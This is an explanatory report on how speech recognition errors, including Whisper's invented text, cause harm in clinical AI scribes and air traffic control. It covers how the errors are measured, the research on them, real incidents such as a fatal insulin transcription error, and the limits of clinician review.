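# Speech recognition errors in clinical records and air traffic control: how they cause harm and how safety is assessed

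## How speech recognition is used in clinics and control rooms, and how its errors are counted

Speech recognition software, which engineering papers usually call automatic speech recognition (ASR), turns live or recorded speech into text. Doctors have dictated to it for years, and many clinics now use newer products that draft the medical note from the conversation in a whole consultation. In air traffic control, training simulators use it in place of the people who used to play the pilots, and researchers have built prototypes that use a controller's radio calls to fill in parts of the controller's screen. In *Ensuring Safety for Artificial-Intelligence-Based Automatic Speech Recognition in Air Traffic Control Environment*, Pinska-Chauvin, Helmke and colleagues (2023) wrote that manufacturers had not yet put the technology into their operational systems.

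In both clinics and control rooms, people act on the text that speech recognition produces. For example, a nurse reads a dose in a patient's record, or a controller reads an altitude beside an aircraft on the radar screen. Most wrong words do no harm but a few could kill someone, which makes it hard to say how good a recogniser is.

### From sound to text

Older recognisers work in two stages, as described in *Characterization of Response Times based on Voice Communication and Traffic Surveillance Data*, a 2022 NASA paper by Lutz, Chatterji and Idris. An acoustic model takes short slices of sound, often 25 milliseconds each, and predicts which phoneme the speaker is uttering. (Phonemes are the basic sounds of a language; English has about 44.) A statistical model then combines the phonemes into words. Its choice is partly a guess, because the sound alone often fits several words. "Fifteen"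 and "fifty" are close even in a quiet room, and may be nearly identical on a crackling radio channel. The software therefore also relies on which words tend to follow which.

Many newer recognisers do the whole job with one neural network, which writes the text piece by piece, basing each piece partly on the sound and partly on the text it has already written. According to The Decoder's *Yes, generative AI for audio can and will hallucinate*, OpenAI says its Whisper model sometimes invents text because it combines transcribing and predicting in this way.

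Prediction helps as long as the audio constrains it. When the audio is poor or contains no speech, the network can still produce likely words, and they read as good English because the network learned from good English. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) call the underlying fault a grounding failure, meaning that the audio no longer adequately constrains the output. In one of their examples, the speaker says that a lot of things about birds "still look like a dinosaur", but the transcript has "other things about her that look like a diamond sword".

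A grounding failure can also produce garbled fragments, one word repeated over and over, or nothing, all of which are easier to spot than fluent errors. In *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, Frieske and Shi (2024) use "hallucination" only for output that is fluent and coherent but unrelated in meaning to the speech. Medical notes need a slightly wider definition, since a single invented drug in an otherwise accurate paragraph is just as much of a problem. Here, a hallucination is any text in a transcript or note that has no basis in what people said. An omission is something clinically relevant that somebody said but the note leaves out.

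### In the clinic

Clinicians use two kinds of speech recognition product. With dictation, the clinician speaks the note itself and the software types it. The only speaker is talking to the machine and knows what the text should be. An AI scribe listens to the conversation between the clinician, the patient and perhaps a relative, then composes a note that nobody dictated. British official documents call this ambient voice technology. In *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance from the MHRA, the British regulator of medicines and medical devices, the term covers AI tools that automatically turn spoken words into text or other outputs.

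The scribe records speech through a microphone, and the product may filter out background noise, cut long silences and label who is speaking. A recogniser turns the recording into a transcript. A large language model, which is a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce likely text, then turns the transcript into a draft note, often following a template. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* distinguishes extractive summaries, which take their content directly from the transcript, from abstractive ones, which combine information into new sentences. The same product may also draft a referral letter, suggest clinical codes or fill in a list of current medications. The draft enters the record only after the clinician has read, corrected and approved it.

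Errors can enter at either software stage. The recogniser may write "fifty" when the doctor said "fifteen", and the language model may then faithfully summarise the wrong transcript. The language model can also introduce an error when the transcript is correct, for example by stating in the draft note that the patient has diabetes when the transcript says the patient's mother has it. Dictation has no summarising step, so it carries only the first of these risks.

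Catching errors then depends on the clinician's review. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the user responsible for checking every note, promptly enough for the check to be meaningful, and for correcting mistakes before anything enters the record. In practice, the clinician mostly compares the draft with memory. A plausible invented sentence may get through, and an omission leaves nothing on the page to notice. The guidance also allows the organisation to delete the recording and transcript after sign-off, unless it needs them to monitor the product. Deletion protects privacy, but nobody can then compare the note with the conversation, so mistakes the clinician missed become much harder to trace.

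### On the radio

Air traffic control had a procedure for checking spoken instructions long before it had speech recognition. A controller addresses an aircraft by its callsign, the spoken name that identifies it on the radio, and gives an instruction. The pilot repeats the instruction, which is called a readback. The European rules of the air are set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012), which Britain has kept in its own law. They require flight crews to always read back level, heading and speed instructions, runway clearances, altimeter settings and new radio channels, among other things. The controller must listen to the readback and correct any discrepancy at once.

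Helmke's *Readback error detection assistant to increase ATM safety and reducing ATCo’s workload* gives an example in which a controller tells "arctic eagle one alfa" to descend to flight level 200. (A flight level is an altitude in hundreds of feet at a standard pressure setting, so 200 is roughly 20,000 feet.) The pilot reads back 220. The controller answers "negative" and repeats the instruction with the right number. In Britain, the prescribed phrase is "NEGATIVE I SAY AGAIN", followed by the correct version, according to *SERA.14075 Exchange of communications* from the CAA, the country's civil aviation regulator.

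Controllers listen to pilots' readbacks, without software, to catch the small share that are wrong. When a controller misses a mistake, it is called a hearback error. In AVweb's *Misheard Mistakes*, a controller describes how this could happen. The controller assigns 4,000 feet, the pilot reads back 3,000, and the controller does not notice. The controller then expects the aircraft to level off at 4,000 while the pilot descends towards any traffic at 3,000.

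Speech recognition adds a second path alongside the human one, which Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues divide into three steps. The software first turns the controller's speech into words, such as "lufthansa two seven victor descend flight level two hundred". It then turns the words into a structured command, DLH27V DESCEND 200 FL. Finally, it displays the result, for instance in the radar label, the small block of text beside each aircraft's symbol.

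Simple rules can handle the middle step because radio phraseology is fairly standard. The NASA pipeline searches for a keyword such as "climb" or "descend" and takes the next number divisible by 100 as the altitude. *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (2026) describes a more recent approach, in which a single speech language model transcribes the call and tags the callsign, command and value.

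The software can also use the list of aircraft on the frequency. This helps it recognise many shortened or garbled callsigns, though it is another case of expectation overriding sound. Helmke, Shetty and colleagues, in *How to Measure Speech Recognition Performance in the Air Traffic Control Domain?*, mention a controller who clearly said "austrian two three one". If the only similar flight on the list is Austrian 331, the recogniser may write "austrian three three one", which is a wrong transcription but quite possibly identifies the right aircraft.

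Once the software has a structured command, it can save the controller some typing. In the radar label that Helmke describes, the controller can accept the new values with a click, reject them or change them. If the controller does nothing, the system accepts them after ten seconds. By contrast, when an AI scribe is used according to the NHS guidance, nothing enters the record until a clinician approves it.

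The software can also compare the controller's command with the pilot's readback and raise a warning if they differ. Matching the words would not work, because pilots rephrase commands. *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*, by Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues, gives an example in which the controller says "reduce one eight zero knots" and the pilot correctly answers "one eighty", though hardly a word matches. The paper's rules therefore compare the structured commands. They allow a missing callsign or unit, but not a left turn in answer to an instruction to turn right.

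### Counting the errors

The usual measure of a recogniser is its word error rate. Someone prepares a correct transcript by hand, and a program finds the smallest number of changes that separates the software's transcript from it:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

S is the number of substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), D the number of deletions, I the number of insertions, and N the number of words the speaker said. A rate of zero means there were no errors. The rate can exceed 100% because there is no limit on how many words the software can insert.

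In two constructed examples, a controller says "good morning speedbird four two descend flight level one two zero" (11 words), and a doctor says "okay so we will start fifteen milligrams once a day" (10 words).

| Setting | What the software gets wrong | Word error rate | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Drops "good morning" | 2/11, or 18% | None |
| Radio | Writes "one one zero" for "one two zero" | 1/11, or 9% | The screen shows the wrong level |
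| Clinic | Drops "okay so" | 2/10, or 20% | None |
| Clinic | Writes "fifty" for "fifteen" | 1/10, or 10% | The note has over three times the dose |

In each pair, the dangerous transcript has half the error rate of the harmless one. The formula gives every word the same weight, even though a digit matters more than a greeting.

In the radio example, the pilot never sees the software's text. The pilot heard "one two zero" and flies to flight level 120, but the label shows 110. A controller who trusts the label may believe that 120 will be free and send another aircraft there. Controllers normally keep aircraft at least 1,000 feet apart vertically, and this one-digit error could eliminate that separation.

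In a long recording, a serious error can affect the word error rate even less. If the software invents one seven-word sentence in a 1,500-word consultation, the rate rises by less than half a percentage point. If it invents text in a clip where nobody speaks, N is zero and the clip has no word error rate. Frieske and Shi also complain that the measure cannot separate a model that hallucinates from one that makes ordinary mistakes. Helmke, Shetty and colleagues call it half of the truth, "but also not less". It is still useful for comparing recognisers on the same recordings, and a recogniser that gets most words wrong will be of little use.

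They propose counting commands instead. The command recognition rate is the share of the controller's commands that the software gets entirely right, including the callsign, the type of command, the value and any conditions. The command recognition error rate counts wrong and invented commands, and the rejection rate counts commands the software failed to extract, both as a proportion of the commands actually given. In the radio example, the descent command still counts as correct if the software drops "good morning" but counts as wrong if it writes "one one zero", so the more serious error now gets the worse score.

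Counting errors separately from rejections is useful because a controller can see that a command is missing and enter it by hand, but may overlook a wrong command because it looks complete. The recognition, error and rejection rates may not add up to 100%, because the software can also output commands that the controller never gave. The error rate counts a wrong altitude and a wrong radio frequency equally.

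Word error rate can measure the accuracy of an AI scribe's transcript, but not of its note, because the note is a paraphrase with no single correct wording. Evaluators have to check the note fact by fact for hallucinations, omissions and distortions, then judge how much each one matters clinically.

### From an error to a risk

Safety engineers start from the hazard, a condition of the system that could lead to harm. A misrecognised digit is an error that creates a hazard when it puts the wrong altitude on a controller's screen. For clinics, NHS England's list of hazards includes missing critical information, incorrect information and delayed outputs. OPSS, the British product safety office, makes risk depend on both severity, which is how bad a hazard's effects would be, and likelihood, which is how probable the harm is. Mistaking "fifteen" for "fifty" might be trivial with one drug and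 fatal with another, and the likelihood of harm depends a good deal on whether a pharmacist checks the prescription.

Aviation also sets a numerical limit, called a safety objective, on how often a given hazard may occur. The limit is stricter for hazards with worse effects. In the European scheme that Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues used, a hazard that would result in an accident must occur less than once per billion flight hours. For a "significant incident", the mildest class with a target, the limit is once per thousand flight hours.

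## Text that nobody spoke: the study of OpenAI's Whisper

OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022. It was accurate and worked in nearly a hundred languages, and developers built it into call centres, voice assistants and medical scribes. The best-known evidence that it invents text is *Careless Whisper* (2024), by Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, who ran 13,140 short recordings through it in the spring of 2023. About 1% of the transcripts contained phrases or whole sentences that nobody had said.

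### Two runs of the same recordings

The recordings came from AphasiaBank, an archive of interviews with people who have aphasia and with a control group. Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain injury, often a stroke, that makes it harder to express oneself in speech. The interviewers asked people to talk about their lives, retell a fairy tale or describe a series of pictures. None of the recordings was a medical consultation. The archive licenses them for research only, so OpenAI had probably not trained Whisper on them.

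The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of English speech from 437 people into clips of about one sentence each. Speakers with aphasia supplied 5,335 clips and the control group 7,805. The clips from speakers with aphasia were about twice as long (15.5 seconds on average, against 7.8) but contained fewer words.

To avoid checking every transcript by hand, the team ran all the clips through Whisper twice, in April and May. Real speech came out much the same both times, while invented text usually changed. When one participant said "pick the bread and peanut butter", the April transcript added a description of combining softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the May transcript added two or three sticks dipped in egg wash. A program picked out clips where the two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the speaker had said, and the researchers then reviewed those clips. This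 method misses any sentence that Whisper invented identically in both runs, so the true number is probably higher.

The researchers confirmed hallucinations in 187 of the 13,140 clips (1.4%). Each clip had two transcripts, and 312 of the 26,280 transcripts contained invented text (1.2%). These counts imply that 125 clips had invented text in both transcripts and 62 in only one. Some press reports mixed up the two counts. Shibu (2024), in *Doctors Are Using AI to Transcribe Conversations With Patients*, wrote that 312 of the 13,140 clips contained hallucinations, which would be 2.4%.

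The 1.4% rate is for clips that averaged only ten seconds. If every ten seconds of speech carried that risk independently, about 70% of fifteen-minute recordings would contain at least one hallucination. Real conversations won't follow this calculation exactly, but it helps explain why people who work with long recordings describe a much worse problem. For the Associated Press investigation *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, Burke and Schellmann (2024) spoke to a University of Michigan researcher who had found hallucinations in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings.

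### What Whisper added

The researchers sorted the invented text by the harm it could do, and put 38% of the 312 transcripts into at least one of three categories:

- **Violence (19%)** covers physical violence, sexual innuendo and stereotypes about groups of people. After a sentence about rescuing a father and a cat, Whisper added a "blood-soaked stroller".
- **Inaccurate associations (13%)** covers invented names, places, relationships and health conditions. One transcript gained a worker "who sustained critical shock".
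- **False authority (8%)** covers the language of YouTubers and newscasters, thanks to viewers, and links to websites. Cinderella danced with the prince, and then came "Thank you for watching!"

The 38% is a share of the transcripts with hallucinations, and amounts to a little under half a percent of all the transcripts, or roughly one in 220. The figure rests on the researchers' judgement of what harm the text might cause if somebody relied on it, since they did not observe anyone coming to harm. Many of the remaining hallucinations were loops, in which Whisper repeated the last few words with small changes.

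The invented health conditions and treatments matter most for a medical record. One speaker described falling ill with "a fairly serious strain of viral something" and stopped there. Whisper added that the speaker took no medication, and then "I took Hyperactivated Antibiotics and sometimes I would think that was worse". *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, gives the full continuation.

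There is no such drug, and antibiotics don't work against viruses, so a doctor reading this would probably notice the error. If Whisper had written "amoxicillin" instead, the sentence would still have been false, but the error would have been much easier to miss.

### Speakers with aphasia

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. The gap remained when Koenecke and colleagues compared clips from people of similar age, gender, race and education (1.8% against 1.2%).

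The researchers suspect pauses are part of the reason. On average, 41% of a clip from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the control group. During a pause, Whisper gets almost no information from the audio, but it can still continue the text it has already written.

Pauses explain only some of the pattern. Among speakers with aphasia, clips with hallucinations were 42.4% voiceless, only slightly more than the 40.6% for clips without them. In the team's statistical model, which also accounted for word count and the speaker's background, pauses had a moderate effect. The odds of a hallucination would be about 2.6 times as high for a clip that was all pause as for a clip with no pauses.

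The link between pauses and hallucinations was stronger in the follow-up, which used longer clips that the team had transcribed in October 2023. Mei and colleagues confirmed 56 Whisper hallucinations, 53 of them in speech from people with aphasia. The odds of a hallucination were about eight times as high for a clip that was all pause as for one with no pause. After the team allowed for pauses and background noise, aphasia still multiplied the odds by about 4.5, so something else about the speech seems to matter too. Koenecke and colleagues expect a similar problem for other people whose speech is halting, including the very old and some non-native speakers.

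All six commercial services that Mei and colleagues tested also made ordinary errors more often for speakers with aphasia, with word error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher than for the control group. The best service, Rev AI, had rates of 12% for speakers with aphasia and 6% for the control group, and the worst, Microsoft's, had 17% and 9%. Rates also differed widely between patients. The average was 11.7% for anomic aphasia, a mild form in which speech stays fluent, and 30.5% for global aphasia, the most severe form. Whisper was third best of the six for anomic aphasia and worst for global aphasia, so a hospital that chose it for its average accuracy could be making a poor choice for its most impaired patients.

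Other studies have found error rates at least as high. *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech* (2024) reported 24.5% for people with aphasia and 12.0% for healthy older people. The worst transcripts either contained large hallucinations or left out whole stretches of speech that the software had wrongly classified as silence. In a 2025 benchmark by Kollapally and Akers, cited in *Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* (2026), the best of four recognisers had a median error rate of about 21%, and all four captured too few verbs.

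### Noise with no speech in it

If missing speech causes hallucinations, recordings with no speech should produce many. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues tested this at AGH University in Krakow in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025). They gave a later version of Whisper, large-v3, 301,317 files of animal noises, everyday sounds, static and silence. The correct transcript of every file was blank, but Whisper wrote words for 40.3% of the files.

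Whisper's hallucinations often repeated the same phrases. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of them, and the ten most common outputs accounted for over half. Phrases further down the list included "subtitles by the amara org community" and "i m not sure what i m doing here". Barański and colleagues attribute much of this to Whisper's training on video transcripts. Subtitles often show a credit or sign-off while nobody is talking, so the network could easily have learned to associate such phrases with silence or background noise.

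How often Whisper invented text depended heavily on the length of the sound and little on its kind. It invented text for 52% of one-second files, 12% of ten-second files and 62% of thirty-second files. Cutting the same sound to a different length usually produced different words.

The researchers then added noise or other sounds to 80 clips of speech that Whisper had transcribed correctly. Adding one second of sound caused almost no problems. When they added thirty-second sounds before the speech, after it or both, they detected hallucinations or loops in 44.5% of the transcripts. A consultation can easily include half a minute without speech, for example while a doctor listens to a patient's chest.

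### Whisper in the consulting room

By October 2024, according to Burke and Schellmann, more than 30,000 clinicians in 40 health systems had started using an AI scribe that the company Nabla built on Whisper. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits. OpenAI advised people not to rely on Whisper for decisions that a transcription error could seriously distort. Microsoft similarly urges caution in high-risk domains in its catalogue entry for the model, *openai-whisper-large*.

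Nabla (2024) replied in *How Nabla uses Whisper* that it had trained its own version of Whisper on 7,000 hours of annotated medical recordings, rather than using the model as OpenAI had released it. Its product also splits each draft note into single facts, and a language model checks every fact against the transcript and what is known about the patient. This check should catch many of the errors introduced when software summarises a conversation. It is weaker against an invented sentence in the transcript, because the transcript will then support the false fact.

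Nabla also ran the 187 clips from the Koenecke study through its own recogniser and, after three rounds of human review, reported no hallucinations (*Assessing the reliability of Nabla's speech-to-text engine*, 2024). This result covers only clips that the researchers had selected because Whisper failed on them in the spring of 2023. Recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI also produced no comparable hallucinations on them. A different recogniser may fail on different clips, and finding those requires testing it on fresh recordings, preferably of consultations.

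Outsiders would struggle to check the notes because Nabla erased the original audio, for what its chief technology officer, Martin Raison, called "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." Nabla answered that storing every consultation by default would create more ethical and privacy problems than it solved. Clinicians could choose to have the audio of a visit stored if their employer allowed it and the patient consented. They also reviewed each note soon afterwards, while they still remembered the visit.

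The privacy concern is serious. But Nabla also wrote that, over 9 million encounters, hallucination "has never been reported as a significant issue". This is weak evidence once the audio is gone, because clinicians can only report the hallucinations they notice. Keeping recordings of only a sample of visits, with consent, would let auditors count the hallucinations that clinicians miss. Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective*, have since called for more principled audits of medical AI scribes, modelled on the monitoring of medical products after they go on sale.

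### Newer recognisers

Whisper improved before the study appeared. In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 clips, and only 12 still produced hallucinations. Chance could not explain most of that drop, because two-thirds of the clips had produced them in both spring runs. The researchers attribute the improvement to an update OpenAI made in late November.

OpenAI has also released successors to Whisper. It reported that one from December 2025 produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than Whisper v2 in an internal test with background noise and silence. OpenAI did not give the underlying rates, so it is hard to say how often the newer model still invents text.

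A more recent model, GPT-Transcribe, accepts a list of keywords that may come up in the recording, such as the names of medicines. This should help with unusual drug names, but OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) tells developers to check for "keyword hallucination", in which a listed word appears in the transcript although nobody said it. If a scribe supplies the patient's old medication list as keywords, the software might add a real drug that the patient stopped taking years ago, which is much more believable than "hyperactivated antibiotics".

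Public rankings don't show how common hallucinations are. In one reported by The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor*, the recogniser ElevenLabs Scribe v2 ranked first with a word error rate of 2.3%, but the ranking does not count hallucinations separately.

### Making Whisper invent less

Whisper is free to download, and people downloaded one version over 4.2 million times in a single month in 2024. Researchers have therefore kept looking for ways to fix it. The simplest is to remove the parts of a recording that contain no speech before Whisper processes the rest. Koenecke recommended trimming silences in an interview for Healthcare Brew's *OpenAI’s transcription tool Whisper makes up words patients have never said*.

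Barański and colleagues compared several such methods on speech to which they had added other sounds:

| Method | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| No fix | 104.8% |
| Whisper's own setting for skipping long silences | 39.8% |
| Deleting loops and phrases that Whisper often invents | 17.1% |
| Removing non-speech first with a good voice detector (SileroVAD) | 8.0% |
| The voice detector plus deletion of loops and phrases | 6.5% |

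Most of the reduction in hallucinations came from the voice detector. Deleting known phrases helps with "thanks for watching", but it can't catch new ones such as "hyperactivated antibiotics", and about a third of the hallucinations in the AGH team's large experiment appeared only once.

Other researchers have changed what happens inside the model. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, found patterns in Whisper's internal activity that distinguish hallucinations, and adjusted that activity while the model ran. This cut the hallucination rate of large-v3 on non-speech audio from 86.88% to 27.33%, with only a small loss of accuracy on speech. (The starting rate is over twice the 40.3% from Krakow, so these percentages depend heavily on the choice of test sounds.)

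Retraining can do better still, though it may teach the model to leave out real speech. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), large-v3 wrote words for 26 of 42 recordings of an empty room. The retrained version that was best at producing no text when nobody spoke also deleted 58% of repeated speech. In a clinic, it might omit the answer of a patient who says "no, no" when asked about chest pain. Another retrained version was better balanced. It wrote words for one of the 42 empty-room recordings and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases in the test, up from 69.8% for the original, but it still wrote words for 47.8% of a larger set of real recordings without voices.

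Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, found the same trade-off with a method that needs no retraining. The method raises Whisper's estimate of the probability that a segment contains no speech, which makes invented text easier to reject but can also cause the software to reject real words. They suggest that products keep doubtful segments and flag them for a person to check. For a medical scribe, that would mean keeping the audio at least until the clinician has listened to those segments.

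## Errors that reached patients: wrong drugs, lost negatives and a fatal insulin dose

A wrong word in a transcript harms a patient only if it goes uncorrected through several steps. It has to get into the draft note, and the clinician has to sign the note without noticing it. The error may then carry over into a letter to another doctor, a prescription or a list of current medicines. Somebody then has to act on it, such as a nurse who gives an injection or a patient who stops taking a tablet. Anyone along the way may catch the mistake, but most people who see it later were not in the room and have no recording to check.

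### Four errors in British notes

Patients in England told their local Healthwatch, part of the statutory patient watchdog, that AI scribes were causing errors in medical records. Their complaints prompted Healthwatch England's research, published in 2026 as *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, a Next Web article relaying a Guardian report, describes four errors.

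One patient was wrongly told that they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis and other conditions. The test result had read "null demyelination", meaning that none was found, but the scribe dropped "null". The Next Web does not say whether the recogniser missed the word or the language model left it out of the summary. Either way, the clinician could have caught the error before signing by comparing the note with the test result, without relying on memory.

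Another scribe made a substitution error, replacing a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name. The clinician's review was again the first chance to catch it. If the wrong name reached a prescription, a pharmacist might have queried a drug that didn't fit the patient's condition or earlier prescriptions.

Some misheard drug names are easy to spot. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, doctors using a Dutch-language scribe report that it transcribed pantoprazole, which reduces stomach acid, as "plantenzorg" (plant care) and nebivolol, a heart drug, as a sentence meaning "patient reports no fun". An error can be harder to notice when the scribe writes the name of another real drug.

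In a third case, a consultant told a patient to ask for a repeat prescription of a migraine drug, but the summary left this out. The consultant could have caught the omission at sign-off by remembering the instruction. After that, only the patient could catch it, because a GP reading the summary would see nothing wrong. A patient who didn't remember the instruction might run out of medicine.

The fourth note recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, an antidepressant the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. The Next Web includes this among the watchdog's cases, but Ziser Dawood, a trainee GP in London, had described what appears to be the same incident a year earlier in *The double-edged sword* (2025). Dawood wrote that nobody had mentioned the drug in the consultation and that it did not appear in the scribe's transcript. The language model must therefore have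 added it while writing the summary, which makes it a hallucination, although The Next Web describes the errors as real sentences that came out slightly wrong.

An automatic comparison of the note with the transcript, like the one Nabla built into its product, should catch this kind of error. In this case the doctor noticed it, so the false instruction may never have reached the patient's record. If it had, the next doctor might have thought the patient was taking an antidepressant and chosen other drugs accordingly. The cardiologists caught a similar error, a line advising a patient who had talked about past cancer treatment to "continue chemotherapy".

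Healthwatch England also quotes a patient whose summary contained a misdiagnosis. This may be the demyelination case. The patient worked in healthcare, recognised the mistake and reported it. The service eventually corrected the summary but called the error a typo. A patient without medical training might well have believed the diagnosis.

### What the poll measured

For the same research, YouGov polled a nationally representative sample of 4,039 adults between 16 and 27 April 2026. In the poll, 38% supported the government's plan to introduce AI scribes and 37% opposed it, while 69% said they would feel more comfortable if the professional clearly committed to checking what the scribe had written.

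The published findings cover attitudes and awareness and do not measure how often scribes make mistakes. Nearly 90% of the 2,795 respondents who had an appointment in the past year were not aware of a scribe being used. Healthwatch England cannot tell how many of them had a clinician who used one without telling them. These patients have less reason to check their notes for the kind of mistake a scribe makes.

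The accounts of errors come from a separate survey, open to anyone, which collected 44 stories. People with a bad experience had more reason to take part, which would make scribes look worse than they are. But patients who never noticed a mistake could not report it. Nobody knows how many consultations the 44 stories were drawn from, so they cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes cause more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians writing their own notes. One contributor found a clinic letter more accurate than some earlier ones. Medical records also contained many mistakes unrelated to scribes. Pharmacy Business reported on an earlier Healthwatch survey about errors in records generally, in which only 17% of the people who had noticed errors said the errors had not affected them, and 20% had struggled to convince staff of medical problems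 missing from the record.

### How eight units of insulin became eighty

None of these British accounts describes a death, but a transcription error did lead to one in Alabama in 2008. Human transcribers made that error, so the case does not show how often software fails. However, a mistake by scribe software could reach a patient by much of the same route.

Sharron Juno, a 59-year-old woman with diabetes, had been in Thomas Hospital for treatment of a clogged dialysis port. She left on 18 March 2008, according to Birmingham Medical News' *Legal Perils of Problematic Transcription* (2013). Rubin, Russell and Cohn (2013), in *Legal Review & Commentary*, give the fullest account of how the wrong dose reached her:

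1. Her doctor dictated a discharge summary and medication orders, including 8 units of Levemir, a long-acting insulin.
2. The hospital's American transcription company passed the work to subcontractors in India, whose staff typed 80 units.
3. A hospital nurse needed the medication details for Juno's admission to a rehabilitation facility. The original forms were unavailable because the records department was scanning them, so the nurse used the typed summary, which the doctor had neither reviewed nor signed.
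4. The nurse copied the dose onto an admission order that carried the doctor's signature.
5. Staff at the rehabilitation facility took the order as valid and gave Juno 80 units.

Juno went into cardiopulmonary arrest. Staff resuscitated her, but she never regained consciousness and died eight days later.

The number looked more official as people copied it. The summary was an unchecked draft, but on the order the number appeared above or beside a doctor's signature, and the facility had no obvious sign that the doctor had never seen it. Rubin and colleagues think a quick check of a drug reference might have prompted a nurse to call a doctor or pharmacist. Eighty units is a large dose, but some people with diabetes need that much, which may be why nobody questioned it.

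Business Alabama's *Top Dollar Jury Awards*, which relies largely on the family's lawyer, adds that the summary contained three critical errors. The lawyer said that supervisors in Mumbai should have reviewed the transcripts but that nobody followed the procedure.

In December 2012 a jury awarded the family $140 million. The Associated Press (2012) reported that the hospital called the verdict excessive and said it would appeal. According to Business Alabama, the hospital and most of the companies later settled confidentially.

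An AI scribe would remove the subcontractors from this chain, but the later steps could still happen wherever staff can copy from a draft before the clinician has signed it, or wherever a computer system adds the signature automatically. Birmingham Medical News expected hospitals to reconsider automatic signatures after the verdict.

### How much review removed from dictated notes

The main safeguard against all these errors is the clinician who reads the draft. The most detailed measurement of this safeguard comes from an older arrangement, in which a professional transcriptionist corrected the software's text before the doctor saw it. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that 144 doctors dictated in 2016 at two American health organisations. The researchers transcribed each recording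 themselves, replaying the audio repeatedly, and compared their transcript with three versions of the note.

They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's future care, including indirectly through billing or lawsuits.

| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one significant error |
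|---|---|---|---|
| Software's draft | 7.4 | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| Signed by the doctor | 0.3 | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

The software made the same kinds of mistakes that British patients reported a decade later. It transcribed Rapamune, which prevents the rejection of transplanted organs, as verapamil, a heart drug. It also inserted "no" before a mention of a blocked bile duct and cut a list of four allergies to one.

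Transcriptionists reduced the number of clinically significant errors by 91%, and the doctors then roughly halved what was left. The doctors were checking much cleaner notes, where the remaining errors were probably harder to find. After both reviews, about one signed note in thirteen still had an error that could affect care. One signed note listed a "grown mass" instead of a groin mass. In another, a prescription for the opioid oxycodone was missing the words "as needed", so it read as a dose to take every four hours.

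Some doctors seem to have barely read their notes before signing them. Transcriptionists marked unintelligible words with question marks and a blank for the doctor to fill in, but 16 signed notes (7.4%) still contained these marks. In three of these notes, the missing word was clinically significant.

Review could also come late. Half the notes went unsigned for about a day or longer, and one went unsigned for 146 days. Other staff could read them in the meantime, as the nurse in Alabama did.

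When two of the study's trained annotators checked the same notes, each missed about 22% of the errors the other found. Finding errors was their only task, so a doctor checking notes between appointments is unlikely to do better.

The signed notes were still fairly accurate, with 0.3 errors per 100 words, compared with 0.45 in typed notes in an earlier study by the same group. But the accuracy of the signed notes depended heavily on the transcriptionists. A clinic that uses an AI scribe usually has no transcriptionist, so the clinician has to find all the software's errors.

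### What clinicians miss in AI drafts

A 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors correct text written by AI. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* describes the design. Twenty primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the doctors removed them before "sending" the replies.

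According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately, and 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts went out unedited. Yet 75% of the participants considered the drafts safe.

The study was small and used messages rather than visit notes. A doctor who has just seen a patient remembers the conversation, which should help them notice some errors. Still, the experiment shows that doctors may approve wrong text while believing it is safe.

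The same thing has happened outside an experiment. Fortune (2025) reported that a false diagnosis from an AI tool ended up in a British patient's record. A clinician was required to review the tool's output first, but the medical practice apparently failed to deal with the errors. The tool may not have used speech recognition, but like an AI scribe, it relied on clinician review as a safeguard.

*Ambient AI in primary care* reports a survey that included 141 British GPs who used scribes. Of these, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. 41% said they corrected nearly all of the documentation, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or less. About half considered the errors minor or insignificant. Review therefore catches many errors, but these answers don't show how many it misses.

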